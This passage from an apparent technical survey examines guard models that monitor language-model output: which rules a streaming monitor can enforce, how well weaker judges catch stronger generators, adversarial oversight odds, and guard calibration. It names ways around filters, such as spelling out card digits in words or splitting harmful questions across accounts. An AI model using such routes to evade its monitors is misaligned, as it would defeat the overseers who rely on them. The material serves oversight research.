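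Einbinder and colleagues report that their filter takes about as long to run as the competing methods. But they gave all the methods the same probe, so the result doesn't show whether a probe is faster than a separate model.

A probe also works with only one generator, because another model's hidden states encode information differently. Under Einbinder and colleagues' procedure, a new probe requires 80,000 to 120,000 answers from the generator, all labeled by a judge. A separate companion reads only text, so an operator can keep it when the generator changes, or use one companion for several providers' models. The operator may still need to recalibrate it, since a new generator writes differently.

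Einbinder and colleagues urge providers to publicly release reliable safety or value classifiers. For a closed model, the provider would have to run a probe itself and return a score with each token, because customers don't have the hidden states the probe reads.

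## What a second model can and cannot catch

Even a second model that never misjudged a text could not enforce some rules, because it has to act before the text is finished. Computer scientists had already worked out these limits for ordinary programs. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that follow a program step by step and halt it if its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and streaming guards work this way.

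### Rules that a halting monitor can enforce

Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only "safety properties". The term is technical and has nothing to do with harm. A rule is a safety property if every text $y$ that breaks it has a beginning after which the damage is permanent:

$$y \text{ breaks the rule} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{for some } t,\ \text{every text that starts with } y_{\le t} \text{ breaks it}$$

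"Never print a card number" is a safety property because once all sixteen digits are in the text, nothing the generator adds can undo the violation. A monitor can therefore stop the text just before the number is complete. "Mention the side effects" is not a safety property, because an unfinished painkiller leaflet that omits them could still list them in its last line.

An operator could set a deadline, for example by forbidding the generator to write more than 100 words before it mentions the side effects. This is a safety property, and a guard can enforce it by stopping the leaflet at word 100, but the reader still won't learn the side effects. Schneider describes a similar rule for shops, under which a seller who has taken a payment may do nothing except deliver. A monitor can enforce that rule, but a seller can comply by doing nothing.

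Other rules can't be checked against a single text, however long the monitor waits. Suppose a shop's assistant can read a file stating that a customer is pregnant, and the assistant recommends vitamins. Whether the reply leaks the file depends on what the assistant would have recommended without it. Schneider calls such rules information flow, and shows that no halting monitor can enforce such a rule exactly. The operator can enforce a stricter rule, such as keeping the file out of the prompt, but this also prevents some harmless uses of the file.

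The formal rule also has to match what the operator meant. Schneider's example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file, which works only if the definition of "send" covers every way to send a message. Similarly, a generator could get around a rule against printing card numbers by spelling out the digits in words. On most cards, the last digit is a check digit that anyone can compute from the others, so stopping the output after fifteen of sixteen digits still reveals the whole number.

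### Withholding and inserting text

*More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) also lets the monitor suppress a step without halting the program and insert steps of its own. A monitor with both powers is called an edit automaton. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) shows how an edit automaton can enforce more than safety properties. It holds back the program's steps while simulating their execution, and releases them once the whole sequence complies.

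A monitor should be sound, meaning that everything it releases obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves the meaning of sequences that already comply. An unnecessary intervention that changes an answer's meaning is a failure of transparency, so a monitor that blocks everything is sound but not transparent.

With generated text, and assuming the program can recognize a mention of side effects, the powers compare as follows:

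| Power | What the program does | "Never print a card number" | "Mention the side effects" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting | Stops the answer | Enforceable | Not enforceable |
| Withholding | Shows the answer only if the finished text passes | Enforceable | Enforceable, but the reader may get nothing |
| Inserting | Adds a sentence before the answer ends | Enforceable only by halting as well | Enforceable |
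| Withholding and inserting | Holds back a passage and rewrites it | Enforceable | Enforceable |

If every run eventually ends, an edit automaton can enforce any rule that a program can check on a single finished run, as long as an empty output is acceptable. A language model's answers do end, because operators set a length limit. But the automaton's extra power comes from delaying what the user sees, and it may have to hold back the entire answer, which amounts to the ordinary check on finished text.

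Bauer and colleagues also considered a monitor that must pass on each step of a compliant run as it happens, like a program that displays tokens immediately. In general, such a monitor can enforce no more by suppressing and inserting steps than by halting alone, unless it has information about how runs end, for example that each one finishes with a special stop symbol. A language model's end token is such a symbol, so the program can display the leaflet as the generator writes it and, if the end token comes up before any mention of side effects, insert a sentence about them before ending.

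A monitor that can hold back or insert actions is still limited by what it's able to withhold or supply. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't pretend to send an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies this to AI agents whose actions are irreversible. An edit automaton can enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate that must allow or block each payment immediately can't enforce this rule, because it has to decide before it's clear whether a confirmation will follow. Inserting is limited too, since a program can add a standard warning to a leaflet but can't add a genuine source for a statistic that the generator made up.

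### Rules about meaning

These results assume that the monitor makes no errors in checking whether a text complies. A parser can check text against a grammar without error, but no program can do the same for Ray's example, a ban on emailing personal information to people outside an approved list. A program can check the recipient against the list, but a model has to judge whether the message contains personal information, and it will sometimes be wrong.

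Unfinished text is even harder to judge, because an opening such as "Mix the bleach with vinegar" can lead to instructions or to a warning. Any threshold will therefore block some texts that would have been harmless and let through some that become harmful. Ray shows that, for a given decision and given information, there is a best possible trade-off between these two errors for any external filter.

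More information can improve the trade-off, and sometimes the companion needs to look beyond the text it is checking. Harm can be spread over several messages. Someone might ask which cleaning products contain chlorine, then which contain acid, then how to seal a room against drafts. Each answer is harmless by itself. A companion that reads the whole conversation might notice the pattern, but not if the questions come from three different accounts. For agents, *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that judges the whole sequence of tool calls, so it can apply rules about order and history that can't be enforced by checking each request separately.

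Harm can also come from what an action does. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether or not the folder holds the only copy of someone's work. The second model would need access to the file system to tell the difference, and a better understanding of language wouldn't help.

### Whether a weaker model can judge a stronger one

To save computation, operators usually choose a companion smaller than the generator. It may then have to judge text that it couldn't have written.

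This isn't hopeless, because judging is often easier than producing. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, give the example of factoring a large number, where finding the prime factors is hard but multiplying them to check takes a moment. The same gap appears in mathematical proofs. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, had three leading models of that year answer recent competition problems, and mathematicians graded every step. Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 4 entirely correct solutions out of 72. As a judge of whole solutions by all three models, it reached a balanced accuracy of 78%. (Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing gives 50%.)

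A separate model also has different faults from the generator. Zhou and colleagues cite concurrent research that found a judge from a different model family particularly effective. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how weaker systems can supervise stronger ones (scalable oversight), notes many examples of small specialized verifiers that improved a strong model in some respect. A companion that only has to notice when the generator promises a refund doesn't need the generator's other abilities.

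The argument against using a companion model is that it may not understand what it reads, and will then tend to approve it. Pandit and colleagues found that weak judges marked nearly every step as correct. Their published scores are the arithmetic and harmonic means of two rates, the judge's accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on incorrect ones. The means determine the two rates but not which is which, so the table assumes that the higher one is always for correct steps, consistent with the finding about weak judges.

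| Judge | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 93% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 90% | 22% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 98% | 10% |

Llama-3.3-70B would be nearly useless as a supervisor here, although it rarely raises a false alarm. gpt-oss-20B caught more than five times as many errors with fewer than a third of the parameters, so size alone doesn't determine how many errors a model catches. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is a process reward model, the kind of scorer that reward-guided speculative decoding relies on.

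Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models of varying strength, each as both generator and judge, on 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. As generators got stronger, judges caught a much smaller share of their wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of the right ones. A judge's own ability to solve problems mattered most at medium difficulty, where better solvers were steadily better judges. It made little difference on easy problems. With strong generators, or on very easy or very hard problems, GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful as a judge than Qwen2.5-7B, because neither helped much.

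In both experiments the generators made honest mistakes. A generator that works against its supervisor is a harder case. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models it with four games between a supervisor and a stronger opponent. The models have Elo ratings, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher is expected to take about 91% of the points. At a 400-point gap, supervision succeeded an estimated 51.7% of the time in a debate game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about back doors in code and 9.4% in a war game. These estimates allow for a chain of supervisors, in which each model, once trusted, oversees a somewhat stronger one. The rates fall further when the supervised systems are stronger.

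None of these experiments had a companion supervise individual tokens, and most didn't concern harmful text. Spotting an insult takes less expertise than checking a proof. But judging whether a paragraph of chemistry would help someone make a weapon is more like checking a proof, and a companion that approves whatever it can't follow would fail on the most dangerous answers. The experiments also used models from 2025 or earlier, and both companions and generators have improved since then.

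### How far to trust a guard's confidence

Reweighting by Bayes' rule treats the companion's score as a probability. If a guard is right only 76% of the time when it reports 90% confidence, every adjustment based on that score will be off. The usual measure of this problem is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a guard's verdicts into bins by confidence and compute

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

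where bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ verdicts, $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ is their average confidence and $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ is the share that are correct. A perfectly calibrated guard scores 0.

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built a guard with better calibration in mind. LLaDA-Guard is an 8-billion-parameter language model that learned to fill in hidden words anywhere in a text. It hides part of the text $x$ and measures how well it can restore the missing words under each of two labels:

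$$s = \log p(x \mid \text{unsafe}) - \log p(x \mid \text{safe})$$

A positive $s$ means that "unsafe" explains the text better. GeDi compares two labels similarly. On seven datasets, LLaDA-Guard had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for the 8B Qwen3Guard.

| Data | LLaDA-Guard | Qwen3Guard 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, average of four datasets | 0.101 | 0.176 |
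| Responses, PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.048 | 0.114 |
| Responses, BeaverTails | 0.142 | 0.120 |
| Responses, XSTest | 0.019 | 0.032 |

Most of the difference comes from prompts. On responses, which matter more for supervising a generator, the averages are 0.070 and 0.089, and Qwen3Guard is better calibrated on BeaverTails. Lek and colleagues also ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, so where a benchmark labels "controversial" text safe, a difference in policy counts as calibration error. Llama Guard 3, an older guard from Meta, scored 0.0951, close to LLaDA-Guard.

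These figures are for complete prompts and responses, so they don't show how well the scores would be calibrated on a partial answer. Running LLaDA-Guard at every token would also take a lot of compute, since each verdict requires six evaluations by an 8-billion-parameter model, three for each of two labels. An operator who only wants to stop answers may not need calibrated probabilities, because a threshold chosen by experiment works with any score that ranks texts well.

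Lek and colleagues tested what guards react to by revealing prompts to them a tenth at a time. The scores of existing guards often jumped from low to near certainty when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, and moving that phrase within the prompt could reverse the verdict. A sudden jump can be correct, since a single word sometimes determines the right verdict, but a streaming guard whose score jumps at the wrong phrase will end the answer before the context that explains the phrase appears.

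In the other test, the guards classified 250 safe responses, each paired once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. Qwen3Guard labeled the same responses unsafe 42 percentage points more often when the prompt was unsafe. The increase was 31 points for WildGuard and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for classifying prompts and responses, gave nearly the same labels in both cases. A guard that labels a response unsafe because the prompt is unsafe can block a polite refusal.

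### Old benchmarks and related judges

The response datasets in that comparison date from 2023 and 2024, so the models that wrote the answers are at least as old. High scores on such text may not carry over to newer generators. In mathematics, Pandit and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3 at finding the first error on ProcessBench, an older benchmark, but 37.3 on their own. Their problems were also harder and more often required full proofs, so stronger generators explain only part of the drop. StreamGuardBench partly avoids this mismatch by using answers from the model that the guard will protect.

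Even fresh answers don't fully reproduce live use if the generator wrote them unsupervised. Ray proves that once blocking changes what a system proposes next, error rates from unsupervised runs may not be enough to determine how the supervised system will perform. Operators therefore need to test the generator and the second model together.

Researchers often evaluate the final answers with the same second model that supervised the generator, or a closely related one. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 answers, 100 of them unsafe, and the second model catches 80 and replaces them with safe ones. If it then grades the results, it passes the 20 it missed, and the measured unsafe rate is zero. An independent judge would find 2% unsafe. InferenceGuard's results and C-SafeGen's certificate both have this weakness. Value-filtered decoding has it to a lesser degree, since the same model labeled the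 probe's training data and judged the final answers. A judge from another model family helps only if it doesn't miss the same unsafe answers, which it may if both models learned from the same labels.

The problem gets worse when a program keeps trying until the judge accepts the result, because each attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. In Lek and colleagues' test of rewriting, LLaDA-Guard finds the words that make a prompt look unsafe and replaces them, a few at a time, until Qwen3Guard accepts the prompt or the edit limit is reached. The reported success rate of 60.7% is therefore the share of prompts that Qwen3Guard eventually accepted. (The rates for the three datasets are 99%, 55% and 17%, which average 57.0%.) Qwen3Guard was also one of the methods tested for finding the unsafe words.

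The judge's acceptance is also weak evidence that the rewritten prompt is still useful. In one example, a user asked for the best ways to cause the end of the world, and the program changed the request to one for the best ways to understand the concept of the universe.
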